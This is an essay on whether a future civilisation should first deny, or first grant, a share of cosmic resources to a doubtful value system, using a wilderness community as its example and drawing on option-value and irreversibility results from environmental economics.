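# Wrongly Excluding and Wrongly Including Value Systems: Which Mistake Can Be Undone?

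## What is the claim that wrongful exclusion is the more reversible mistake?

Writers on the long-term future often imagine a civilisation that can send settlers or machines to other stars and has to decide who may use them. Its members disagree about what is worth bringing about. Some want ordinary human towns with less disease, some want as much happiness as a galaxy can hold, and others want temples or forests. A *value system* is such a view together with the people or other agents who would use resources to pursue it, and its *share* is the part of future resources that those agents may use as they see fit. The decision is hard when most of the others find a value system abhorrent but may be mistaken about it. One argument is that they should refuse it a share for now, because a later generation could still grant the share but could not undo any suffering that granting it now had caused.

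### Dividing the stars

Groups that disagree about what is good can trade instead of fighting over it. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty and does not think animals matter morally. Victoria gives 1 percent of her income each year to fight poverty, and in return Paul stops eating meat. Neither would have done this without the trade, and each thinks the world is better for it.

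The same could happen on a much larger scale. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical case in which most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get very nearly what they most wanted. Such a trade works because the two groups want different things. Forethought expects much less from trade when each group wants as much matter as possible for incompatible uses.

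In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) considers a harder dispute, between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are, while the welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitats. If the two sides are equally strong and fight for total control, each has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 to it and otherwise gets 0, for an expected value of 50. In a compromise, the welfarists could instead remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care least about, and make up some of the loss with robot animals and with simulations in which nothing suffers. Tomasik guesses that each side might then get about 60 for certain.

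He thinks such a division is easiest at the beginning, before the first self-replicating probes leave. After that, distance makes collective decisions slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, is 110 million light-years across, so a parliament at its centre would need 110 million years to gather its members' views and send back a decision.

Tomasik's deep ecologists could bring to the bargaining table a request that robots cannot satisfy. A *wilderness community* might ask for star systems of its own, which it would fill with wild ecosystems, including real predators and prey, and then leave alone. Its members agree with the philosopher Ned Hettinger, whom Tomasik quotes, that respect for nature includes "painful killings for the purpose of life support". These worlds may be a great good, with an enormous variety of living things where there had been only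 rock, but they may also consist largely of animals that starve or are killed by predators. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret considers it plausible that suffering would be very common in the lives of animals on newly seeded planets, and might even predominate, as he believes it does in most wild lives on Earth.

### Two ways to be wrong

A *wrongful exclusion* denies a share to a value system that should have had one. The civilisation would commit one by turning the community away if the wilderness worlds would have been a great good. Granting the request would be a *wrongful inclusion* if the worlds would be mostly hunger and predation. Majority rule makes wrongful exclusion easy because, as Forethought points out, a majority can ban things that it cares little about and that a minority values highly.

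A wrongful inclusion can do great damage even with a small share of resources. In a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, considers people who would sincerely prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and supposes that the same resources can produce a hundred times as much bad as good. At that ratio, a 1% share does slightly more harm than the other 99% can do good. The ratio is only a supposition, and nobody builds a wilderness in order to torment its animals, but the example means that the small number of stars the wilderness community wants is not enough to settle its case.

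Some of the doubt about the community is factual, such as how much a fish feels and how many wild lives contain more pain than pleasure. But people could agree on every fact about a forest and still disagree about whether its wildness has value in itself, or whether the hawk's good life makes up for the vole's bad death. This remaining doubt is *moral uncertainty*. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) quotes William MacAskill and his co-authors, who define it as uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones.

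People may, however, be quite sure that the wilderness community is wrong. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) gives two reasons to distrust that feeling. The first is inductive: nearly every past society committed grave wrongs, and many of the people involved sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Our evidence that we have got everything right is much like theirs, so we probably have large blind spots too.

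Williams's other reason is arithmetical. If we are 95% confident in each of fifteen independent moral claims, the chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95^15, or about 46%. So we could have good grounds for each claim and still be more likely than not to be catastrophically wrong about at least one.

If a civilisation has excluded fifteen value systems, each with 95% confidence, and its errors are independent, the chance that it has wrongly excluded at least one is about 54%. The errors are probably not independent, since the same judges would have reached all fifteen verdicts using the same principles. That lowers the chance that they made any mistake, but it also means that one false principle could lead them to wrongly exclude several value systems at once.

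Williams writes as a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral facts we can be wrong about. A reader who rejects realism can restate the worry as Arbital does, by asking whether we would change our minds after more thought.

None of this shows whether the civilisation should risk excluding too much or including too much. Williams himself warns that hedging fails when there are opposite ways to go badly wrong. A country may fight too many foreign wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants, so neither fighting more nor fighting fewer is morally safe. Exclusion and inclusion seem to be another such pair. The argument from reversibility is an attempt to choose between them by comparing how easily each mistake can be undone.

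### The argument

It runs as follows.

1. A civilisation that judges a doubtful value system may wrongly exclude it or wrongly include it.
2. An excluded value system can return later, provided that someone has kept records of it or resources for it.
3. Nothing can undo suffering that has already happened.
4. Better moral judgement may come later.
5. So, when in doubt, exclude first.

To *exclude first* is to deny the value system its share now while keeping the option to grant it later. For the wilderness community, this would mean leaving its planets barren and storing genomes, ecological records and the community's own writings while people continued to study what animals feel and debate what wildness is worth. If they conclude that the worlds would be good, the seeding begins late. If the civilisation had instead seeded the planets at once and later concluded that they were dreadful,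 it could stop, but many generations of animals would already have starved.

Both decisions are reversible, at least in principle. A civilisation can admit a value system that it once turned away, and it can end a share that it once granted. But it cannot undo the suffering that followed a mistaken inclusion, or recover the good that a mistakenly excluded value system would have produced while it was excluded, along with whatever its adherents lost in that time. Premises 1 to 4 therefore need a further premise to reach the conclusion, which is that the loss from mistaken exclusion is smaller than the suffering from mistaken inclusion, once we account for how likely each mistake is.

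Ending an inclusion may also be difficult. An order to stop, sent from the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, would take 55 million years to reach the edge. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay on how value systems might divide the cosmos, raises the possibility that territory in space will be much easier to defend than to capture, in which case the wilderness community could refuse to leave. This strengthens the case for caution about inclusion, but it also counts against premise 2, since whoever takes the empty planets in the meantime could refuse to leave as well.

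Premise 4 needs to be as modest as it is. Forethought doubts that longer reflection will bring people closer together. In its analogy, two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The record of moral progress is also weak evidence on its own, because the people who judge it hold the values that history happened to produce. A later verdict on the wilderness community might therefore be different without being better. The safest part of the premise is about facts, since later generations could know much more about the inner lives of animals even if they agreed no more than we do about ethics.

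The first of the two strongest replies to the argument is that delay forfeits astronomical value. This is an objection to the unstated premise that waiting does less harm, and to the comfortable reading of premise 2, that an excluded value system loses nothing if it later returns. Williams makes a version of this point about a society that tries to avoid wrongdoing by doing as little as possible. He rejects the plan because the society would neglect its positive duties and learn nothing that might improve its conduct. A civilisation that excludes first can go on learning, but if it has a duty to let good worlds exist, it neglects that duty while it waits.

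The other reply is that exclusions tend to become permanent. This is a direct objection to premise 2, because a value system that could return in principle may never do so in practice. It also makes premise 4 less useful, because better judgement helps only if somebody is still able and willing to act on it. Williams's example of a decision designed to last is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the matter. The amendment would have entrenched a terrible inclusion, but legislators could write the same kind of clause to forbid a practice.

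### Where the parts come from

The argument has no standard statement and is assembled from parts. Environmental economists supplied the idea that it can be worth postponing an irreversible act, such as flooding a valley, until more is known (they call the gain from waiting quasi-option value). The special weight on suffering comes from *suffering-focused* ethics, a family of views that put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), for instance, includes a piece on giving extreme suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh it. People with such views do not necessarily want to exclude everyone else. Tomasik, whose main concern is to reduce suffering, has strong reservations about settling space but would let others pursue it, hoping they will keep safeguards in return.

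The concern with keeping options open comes from writing on the long-term future. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* treats keeping options open as a defence against lock-in, an event after which a civilisation's values are very unlikely ever to change, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* explains. MacAskill adds, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that if some values must be locked in, they should be open-minded and morally exploratory ones. This advice supports delay before doing anything permanent, but it also supports having many value systems around to explore, which is a problem for a policy of exclusion.

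The Arbital article comes closest to making the whole argument, though it is about AI. It discusses coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent machine, if its makers could reliably control its aims, should do whatever existing humans would agree in wanting if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. One of Arbital's reasons for consulting only humans, and not other mammals, is that including other mammals could make an error permanent. If leaving them out is the error, the better-informed humans whose wishes the machine works out would notice and include them. This dispute is about whose wishes count rather than who gets which stars, but it has the same asymmetry, in that later judgement can correct only one of the two mistakes.

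Arbital concedes that this reasoning by itself excludes far too many. The people who build the machine could use it to leave out the rest of humanity. They could argue that including everyone might be a mistake, and that if it isn't, their own improved wishes would lead to everyone being included. Arbital rejects this step on the separate grounds of fairness and the danger of conflict, since living people can protest and withdraw their support. A policy of excluding first has the same weakness, because almost every value system looks doubtful to somebody. The policy needs a rule for how much doubt justifies exclusion and whose doubt counts.

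Moret rejects the assurance that later judgement will bring in those who belong. If the machine consulted only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it, they might on reflection give everyone else's interests full weight, but few of us would accept the risk that they would not. Moret also thinks that exclusion can cause vast suffering. A civilisation that gives animals no say is more likely to spread wild nature to other planets because some people love the look of it, which is close to what the wilderness community wants. So the asymmetry depends on who is left out. Excluding the wilderness community prevents whatever suffering its worlds would contain. But if the civilisation excludes Tomasik's animal welfarists, and nobody else would have objected to those worlds, animals suffer because of the exclusion, and readmitting the welfarists later does not help the animals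 that have already died.

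## How much is it worth to wait for better information before an irreversible choice?

Economists worked out the case for waiting by studying proposals to destroy wild places that nobody could restore, the opposite of the wilderness community's request. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, in which case an efficient policy would restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, which he called the irreversibility effect. Neither result assumes that planners dislike risk, so even a planner who cares only about the average outcome should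 sometimes hold back when ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead.

### Why leave the land wild for now?

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain the reasoning using the example of a tract of wild land and two periods, now and later. A planner can develop the land in either period, but she cannot undo the development. She knows what developing it now would be worth in the first period. She doesn't yet know what development or preservation will be worth in the second, but she will find out before that period begins.

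A planner who has left the land undeveloped can pick the better option once she learns what preservation is worth, but if she has already developed it, she can't use that information. Suppose that in the second period development will be worth 6 and preservation will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 5 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would develop and get 6. A planner who waits to find out gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 8. The extra 2 is the value of being able to learn before she decides.

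Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial, so a successful hybrid could spare farmers from sowing every year. They imagine a planner who must decide, before anyone knows whether the plant is useful, whether to develop the land where it grows. They assume only a 25% chance that preservation will bring any benefit, against 90% for development. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected later benefit is $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. Even so, the chance to learn is worth $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop at once only if doing so brings at least that much more than preservation in the first period.

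The model assumes that the planner learns just as much whether or not she develops the land. That is reasonable for the corn, since researchers learn about it by studying the plant, not by building on the land, but the case for waiting is weaker where people can learn only by going ahead. The model also treats development as all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose how much to develop.

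*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) proposes another way to think about the value of waiting, as a tax on developing land early. The right tax is the expected later loss in the cases where the planner develops the land, learns that she was wrong and would reverse her decision if she could. The tax is zero if nothing she might learn would change her mind. It should also be zero if she can reverse the decision freely, because reversing it would avoid the later loss.

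### Traeger's rule

A planner who postpones a project may gain in two ways: she may learn something, and she may still be able to carry out the project later even if she learns nothing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two. Let V(1) be the expected value of going ahead now, which commits her in both periods. The value of not going ahead now depends on what she can do afterwards:

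- *Postponing with learning*, Vˡ(0): she finds out the truth and then decides whether to go ahead in the second period.
- *Postponing without learning*, Vᵖ(0): she can still go ahead in the second period, but she has to decide on what she knows today.
- *Now or never*, Vⁿ(0): she has no second chance, so declining now means declining for good.

In symbols, let θ be the unknown truth, u₁ and u₂ the payoffs in the two periods, and x₂ her second-period choice, which is 1 if she goes ahead and 0 if she doesn't. E is an average over the possible values of θ, and max picks the better choice of x₂. Then:

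Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

The first two formulas differ only in the order of E and max. If the planner will learn the truth before choosing, she can make the best choice in each case, so we average the values of those choices. Otherwise, she has to make one choice for all cases, so she picks the one with the highest average value.

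Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares going ahead with never going ahead. Its measure is the net present value, NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), and it recommends the project if this is positive. Traeger adds two quantities:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

*Quasi-option value* (QOV) is the value of learning to someone who has postponed the decision. *Simple option value* (SOV) is the value of being able to go ahead later without having learned anything. Neither can be negative, because nobody has to use the information or the second chance. The rule is to act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV. Since QOV + SOV = Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), this condition is equivalent to V(1) > Vˡ(0), which means that going ahead now is better than waiting, learning and then choosing.

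In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its NPV is 1. If the project starts a period late, he multiplies its costs and benefits by a discount factor β, which is between 0 and 1 because we value later things less. Without learning, a late start is worth only β, so there is no reason to wait. But if the planner learns during the delay whether the project will pay off, she can skip it when it would fail. This saves her the cost of 1 half the time, which adds β/2. Waiting is then worth 1.5β, so she should wait if β is greater than 2/3.

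Investment theory has a related measure, the Dixit-Pindyck option value, for a firm deciding whether to build a widget factory before it knows the future price of widgets. It is the value of the firm's best choice when it can invest now or later, minus the value of its best choice when it can invest only now or never. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this is equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger shows that the two can differ. In his example with β at 0.9, the quasi-option value is 0.45, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.35, which is the 1.35 from waiting minus the 1 from investing at once.

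There is little evidence on how large these values are. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, reviews a handful of attempts to measure them. Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's tropical forests justified conserving more of them, but that this mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' value right. Corrigan and colleagues, by contrast, asked people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated that the cost of committing now, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement. They had only 158 respondents, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

 

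### The wilderness community's planets

The same calculation works for a value system whose supporters ask for a share. Suppose the civilisation thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the wilderness worlds would be good, and expects to learn the truth between the two periods. In the first period, while the community is seeding its planets, the worlds are worth +1 if they are good and −3 if they are bad. In the second, when life has spread, they are worth +10 or −30. A barren planet is worth 0, and there is no discounting. The figures are invented, and they make the harm in the bad case three times the benefit in the good case.

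Suppose first that nobody can end the community's share after granting it. Including the community now gives 11 over the two periods if the worlds are good and −33 if they are bad:

0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 33 = 2.2

Since never including it is worth 0, the NPV is also 2.2, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour granting the share at once.

If the civilisation excludes first but learns nothing, it can still include the community in the second period, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. This is the simple option value (SOV). If it does learn the truth, it includes the community only when the worlds would be good, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Learning therefore adds 6, which is the quasi-option value (QOV). The SOV and QOV sum to 8, well above the NPV of 2.2, so the civilisation should wait.

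The quasi-option value of 6 is also Graham-Tomasi's tax. It is the 0.2 chance that the civilisation will want to end the share and be unable to, multiplied by the resulting second-period loss of 30. Inclusion would be justified only if its expected first-period gain exceeded 6, but that gain is only 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. With these payoffs, the civilisation should grant an irrevocable share immediately only if it is more than about 97% confident that the worlds would be good, compared with 75% under the ordinary rule.

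This result depends on learning. Without it, waiting is worth 2 and including now is worth 2.2, so the civilisation should not wait. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve our ignorance. But the civilisation doesn't need to become certain. Suppose its later inquiry gives the right verdict only 60% of the time, whether the worlds are good or bad, and it follows that verdict. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 30 = 2.4, still slightly more than including now. So even a fairly weak premise that moral judgement may improve later can support waiting. However, verdicts that are no more accurate than a coin toss add nothing to the value of waiting.

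None of this supports excluding the community for good, which is worth 0 in the example. The 8 comes only from cases where the civilisation learns that the worlds would be good and then grants the share. The 8 is also the whole value of waiting, so the civilisation should not add a bonus for keeping its options open. The OECD chapter quotes the economist A. Myrick Freeman and his co-authors, who say that quasi-option value is a benefit of deciding better and that somebody who has already compared the best plans does not need to calculate it separately.

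### If the civilisation can end the share

Now suppose that the civilisation can end the share as soon as it learns the truth, and leave everything else as it was. If the worlds are good, including the community now still gives 11. If they are bad, the civilisation suffers the first-period loss of 3 and then stops, so it avoids the loss of 30. The four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | If the worlds are good (0.8) | If they are bad (0.2) | Expected value |
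|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Include now, irrevocably | 11 | −33 | 2.2 |
| Exclude first, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Include now, revocably | 11 | −3 | 8.2 |
| Exclude for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Including now is slightly better than waiting. Under either policy, the civilisation enters the second period knowing the truth and free to choose, and the expected value of that period is 8. The policies differ only in the first period, when inclusion has an expected value of 0.2 and exclusion has 0. A mistaken inclusion does three times as much harm in that period as a mistaken exclusion, but it is only a quarter as likely.

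If the share is revocable, the civilisation can therefore decide about the first period by considering that period alone. With these payoffs, it should include the community if it is more than 75% confident that the worlds would be good, as the ordinary rule recommends. Consistent with this, *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, a paper on investment theory, remarks that reversible investment is the only case in which anyone has suggested that the ordinary rule gets the timing of deferrable projects right.

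The animals' suffering in the first period is permanent, as a defender of excluding first might object, and that is why the −3 stays in the table after the civilisation has stopped. Increasing the loss because the suffering is permanent would count the same suffering twice in the expected-value calculation.

The +1 that a wrongful exclusion forgoes in the first period is lost just as permanently. In Traeger's model, irreversibility has the narrower meaning that a planner who goes ahead in the first period has no choice left in the second. Waiting is so valuable in the irrevocable version because the civilisation learns the truth before the −30 arrives but can no longer prevent it.

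Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, accept that many things besides extinction are irreversible, and distinguish among them by how hard it is to lessen the consequences. For suffering, the question is whether a later good can make up for it. If it can't, that may be a reason to give the −3 much more weight, or to reject any calculation that lets the good worlds outweigh it. In the example, waiting would be better than even a revocable share if the first-period harm were greater than 4 instead of 3. But the civilisation would then be waiting because the first period was a bad bet, and it would have the same reason to refuse if it expected to learn nothing.

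The option-value argument requires inclusion to be hard to end, but it doesn't have to be impossible. Suppose that when the civilisation learns that the worlds are bad, it succeeds in ending the share with probability s. Including now is then worth 2.2 + 6s, which exceeds the value of waiting, 8, only if s is above about 0.97. So even a small doubt about whether the community would give up its planets makes waiting better, because the harm still to come is ten times the harm already done.

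That comparison assumes that the civilisation will certainly admit the community if it learns that the worlds would be good. If it will do so only with probability t, waiting is worth 8t. When both mistakes are equally easy to correct (s = t), including now is better however hard correction is. If each correction succeeds 90% of the time, including now is worth 7.6 and waiting is worth 7.2. With these figures, excluding first is better only if a mistaken exclusion is easier to correct than a mistaken inclusion.

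## When does the case for waiting weaken or reverse?

In the wilderness example, excluding first did best when the civilisation could admit the community later but could not end a share once it had granted one. Climate policy is harder because caution is partly irreversible too. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before we know how much harm they do. But a country that replaces its coal plants with gas plants cannot get its money back if the harm turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait. Kolstad (1996) describes both reasons in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

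### When caution also uses something up

In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr imagine a planner watching a pollutant that builds up, slowly decays and fluctuates at random. She can pay once for a permanent cut in emissions, and must decide how much pollution to tolerate first. A little uncertainty about future pollution may make her act earlier or later than she would with none. If the cut is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, the lasting pollution matters more and she acts earlier. The risk of wasting the money matters more as the cut gets more expensive. They conclude that there is no simple irreversibility effect when both choices have permanent consequences.

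If the uncertainty is large enough, however, she should cut emissions at once, for a reason unrelated to learning. Damage in the model rises faster than the amount of pollution, so bigger fluctuations raise the expected damage while the cost of the cut stays the same.

According to Saphores and Carr, Robert Pindyck found that uncertainty about the social cost of pollution delays investment in cutting it, and Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that the irreversibility effect depends on technical assumptions about the planner's preferences and how she learns. Fisher and Narain (2003) found that sunk costs reduce early investment in cutting emissions more than long-lasting gases increase it. However, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming have a reason to reduce them now.

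The civilisation faces a similar conflict. The suffering that a mistaken inclusion creates is like the lasting pollution, and the resources that a mistaken exclusion loses are like the money sunk in the gas plants. Suppose the civilisation learns the truth while it waits, but planets may move out of reach in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 8 if it loses no planets and 4 if it loses half. Waiting is still better than granting an irrevocable share, which is worth 2.2, unless the civilisation loses more than about 72% of the planets. But a revocable share was already slightly better than waiting, and losing planets widens the gap.

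In some cases inaction is the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, discuss sewage that fills lakes with algae. An authority that treats the sewage can stop if the lake turns out to have been safe. If it does nothing, the trout may disappear and another fish take their place, so that the trout never return even when the water is clean again. Similarly, an excluded value system might be unable to return after the exclusion was lifted if others had settled its planets.

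Fisher and Hanemann give a general way to compare the two choices, which is to ask how much later information would be worth after each of them. The prospect of learning favours whichever choice makes the information more useful. In the wilderness example, learning the truth is worth 6 to a civilisation that can still act on it and nothing to one that can't. There are four possibilities:

| What the civilisation can reverse | Value of learning after exclusion | Value of learning after inclusion | Effect of learning on the choice |
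|---|---:|---:|---|
| Exclusion only | 6 | 0 | Favours exclusion by 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 | None |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | None |
| Inclusion only | 0 | 6 | Favours inclusion by 6 |

The case for starting with exclusion assumes that the civilisation is in the first row, where only exclusion can be reversed. If it can reverse neither decision, it has to choose based on what it knows today, and inclusion is worth 2.2 while exclusion is worth 0. In the last row, only inclusion can be reversed, so the argument from reversibility supports starting with inclusion.

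### Choices of degree

The civilisation could also give the community some of the planets it wants. Epstein (1980) studied choices of this kind in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. He asked how planners with the same beliefs today should differ in what they do now if they expect different amounts of information before they choose again.

If a planner must either commit fully or wait, the prospect of better information can never make an irreversible commitment more attractive, because she can use the information only if she has waited. But if she can commit partially, she will usually have something left to decide later, however much she commits now. Information then helps her after either a small or a large commitment, and it is not obvious in which case it helps more.

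Epstein's condition settles, in some cases, whether the prospect of better information favors waiting. Let *x* be the size of today's commitment, *p* the planner's beliefs when she chooses again, and J(*x*, *p*) the best result she can then expect. The slope of J in *x* is what a slightly larger commitment would add to that result. Better information spreads out her later beliefs, since she will more often be nearly sure. If the slope is concave in *p*, this spread lowers it on average, so she should commit less today; if it is convex, she should commit more. If it is neither, the answer depends on exactly what information she will get.

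Suppose the civilisation can seed any fraction of the planets now and add more later, but can never take one back. If the worlds later look good, it will seed all the planets, so seeding some early makes no difference to the second period. If they look bad, it cannot undo the seeding it has already done. On today's beliefs the worlds look good, so seeding early causes no loss in the second period. But if the civilisation is going to learn the truth, seeding all the planets early carries the same expected loss of 6 as Graham-Tomasi's tax, and seeding a fraction of them carries that fraction of the loss. The prospect of learning is therefore a reason to seed fewer planets now.

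The irreversibility effect therefore still holds in this choice of degree. It also holds in one of Epstein's own examples, where a planner can turn any amount of farmland into highways but can never turn a highway back into farmland. The more she will learn about the value of each, the more farmland she should keep.

The effect can fail when today's choice also changes how much later choices matter. In another of Epstein's examples, a person divides her wealth between three periods and will learn something about the return on her investments before the second period. This gives her a reason to save more, because she can use what she learns only on money she hasn't spent. But it also gives her a reason to spend more today, because better information means she will invest better and be richer later. Which reason prevails depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra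 money loses its value to her as she gets richer. The information leads her to save more if this measure is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, show that the effect also depends on the standard models' assumption that going further costs nothing and going back is impossible. When they replace this assumption with costs that rise gradually, learning no longer always favours caution, even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's problem about cutting down a forest. They attribute this to learning favouring decisions that make later mistakes more expensive, because someone who expects to know more also expects to make fewer mistakes. For the same reason, a civilisation that expects to recognise bad worlds early might accept a riskier arrangement now.

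Economists disagree about how often the irreversibility effect fails in practice. Gollier and Treich think in *Option Value and Precaution* that the advice to preserve flexibility has "a weak economic basis" because other effects interfere. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that conditions like Epstein's are sufficient but not necessary for the effect. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they accept that it fails for people who are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which fits Epstein's savings example.

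The two sides disagree partly because they are trying to prove different things. Salanié and Treich want a result that holds whatever the planner believes and whatever she will learn, and very few problems allow one. Narain and her co-authors ask whether the effect holds in particular problems, where it often does. The civilisation has a particular problem, so it should not worry too much about the lack of a general theorem. But it can't assume that a smaller share is always the more cautious choice. If life spreads from the first planets to others, or if the share gradually gets harder to end, the civilisation has to work out the consequences of each size of share.

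### Learning by trying

All these calculations assume that the civilisation learns the same amount whatever it does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, call this *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, development itself produces the information. An oil company that wants to know whether there is enough oil off the coast of California probably has to drill a well. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think independent learning, as with the wild corn, is more common when the uncertainty is about environmental damage.

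The civilisation would probably learn both by studying and by trying. Scientists can study what a fish feels without sending any fish to another star. It is harder to see how they could find out whether a newly seeded ecosystem would settle down or go through repeated famines without seeding one. Some of the community's claims are also about what it is like to live beside such a place.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible, society needs different "experiments in living" as well as different opinions, and that the worth of a way of life should be proved in practice. On this view, a society that bans an unpopular way of life loses evidence about whether the ban was a mistake.

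Suppose the civilisation learns nothing while it excludes the community, so waiting is worth only 2. Suppose also that it can run a revocable trial on 1% of the planets, and that the trial reveals the truth. In the first period, the trial is worth 1% of what full inclusion would be worth, or 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. In the second period, the civilisation knows the truth and can include the community fully or not at all, which is worth 8. The trial is therefore worth 8.002 in total.

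| Policy | If the truth emerges anyway | If only trying reveals it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Include fully now, irrevocably | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Exclude first | 8 | 2 |
| Run a revocable 1% trial | 8.002 | 8.002 |
| Include fully now, revocably | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The trial adds almost nothing to waiting when the truth will emerge anyway, but it is worth four times as much as waiting when the truth won't. Full revocable inclusion does slightly better, but only because these payoffs make the first period a good bet, and only if the civilisation can end the share. With a trial, the civilisation could be much less sure of its ability to do so. Even if it could never shut the trial down, the policy would be worth about 7.94, provided that the trial stayed at 1% and did not spread.

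The trial could also be much crueller than the example assumes and still be better than waiting and learning nothing. Waiting would be better only if the first-period harm in the bad case, at full scale, were more than about 3,000 instead of 3. The civilisation should worry more about whether so small a trial would be informative. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the case for limited development depends on how much development it takes to learn something. The civilisation might learn almost as much from one planet as from a thousand, in which case 1% is more than it needs. But if the worst problems appear only after a million years, or only when many living worlds exchange species, a small and early trial could give false reassurance.

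The trial is also open to a moral objection, because it experiments on beings who may suffer. Mill's defence of experiments doesn't overcome this objection, because he wanted people to be free to try different ways of life so long as they did not injure others, and the hungry animals on a seeded planet count as others. Mill disapproved of polygamy among the Mormon settlers of Utah, but he thought outsiders had no right to suppress it by force, since the settlers had moved to a remote place. His condition was that anyone unhappy there must be free to leave. The wilderness community also wants a remote place for itself, but the animals there could not leave.

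A defender of the trial can reply that refusing it may expose more animals to harm. With the payoffs above, a civilisation that waits and learns nothing should still include the community at full scale in the second period. That carries a 0.2 chance of a loss of 30, so the expected harm is 6. The expected harm from the trial is 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006, a thousandth as much, and the trial would prevent the larger loss.

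This reply fails against someone who would never allow full inclusion without better evidence. For her, the alternative to the trial is empty planets, so the trial adds suffering that would not otherwise exist. If she also thinks no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering, learning that most of the worlds would be good has little value to her. The trial might then be justified only if its designers could begin with microbes and plants, and later add animals that almost nobody thinks can suffer. Such a trial would show whether the ecosystems were stable, but it would provide much less evidence about whether a hawk's life makes up for a vole's death.

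### Would later judges recognise the truth?

The case for waiting has so far relied on a trial that reveals the truth with certainty. If the trial is fallible but equally accurate for good and bad worlds, its result is worth acting on only if it is right more than about 57% of the time. Below that, the civilisation would do better to ignore the result and rely on its original 80% confidence. Accuracy above 57% is easy to reach on a factual question, but it may be hard to reach on a moral one if there is no reason to expect the people who read the results to get closer to the right answer.

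Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that people would come to agree on moral questions, even with the help of superintelligent AI. It accepts that such systems could correct factual errors and mistakes in reasoning, and could let each person explore what they would think after millions of years of reflection. If most moral disagreement comes from such errors, people might end up with much the same views. But they may start with different values and trust different ways of reflecting, and then they could disagree without anyone making a mistake.

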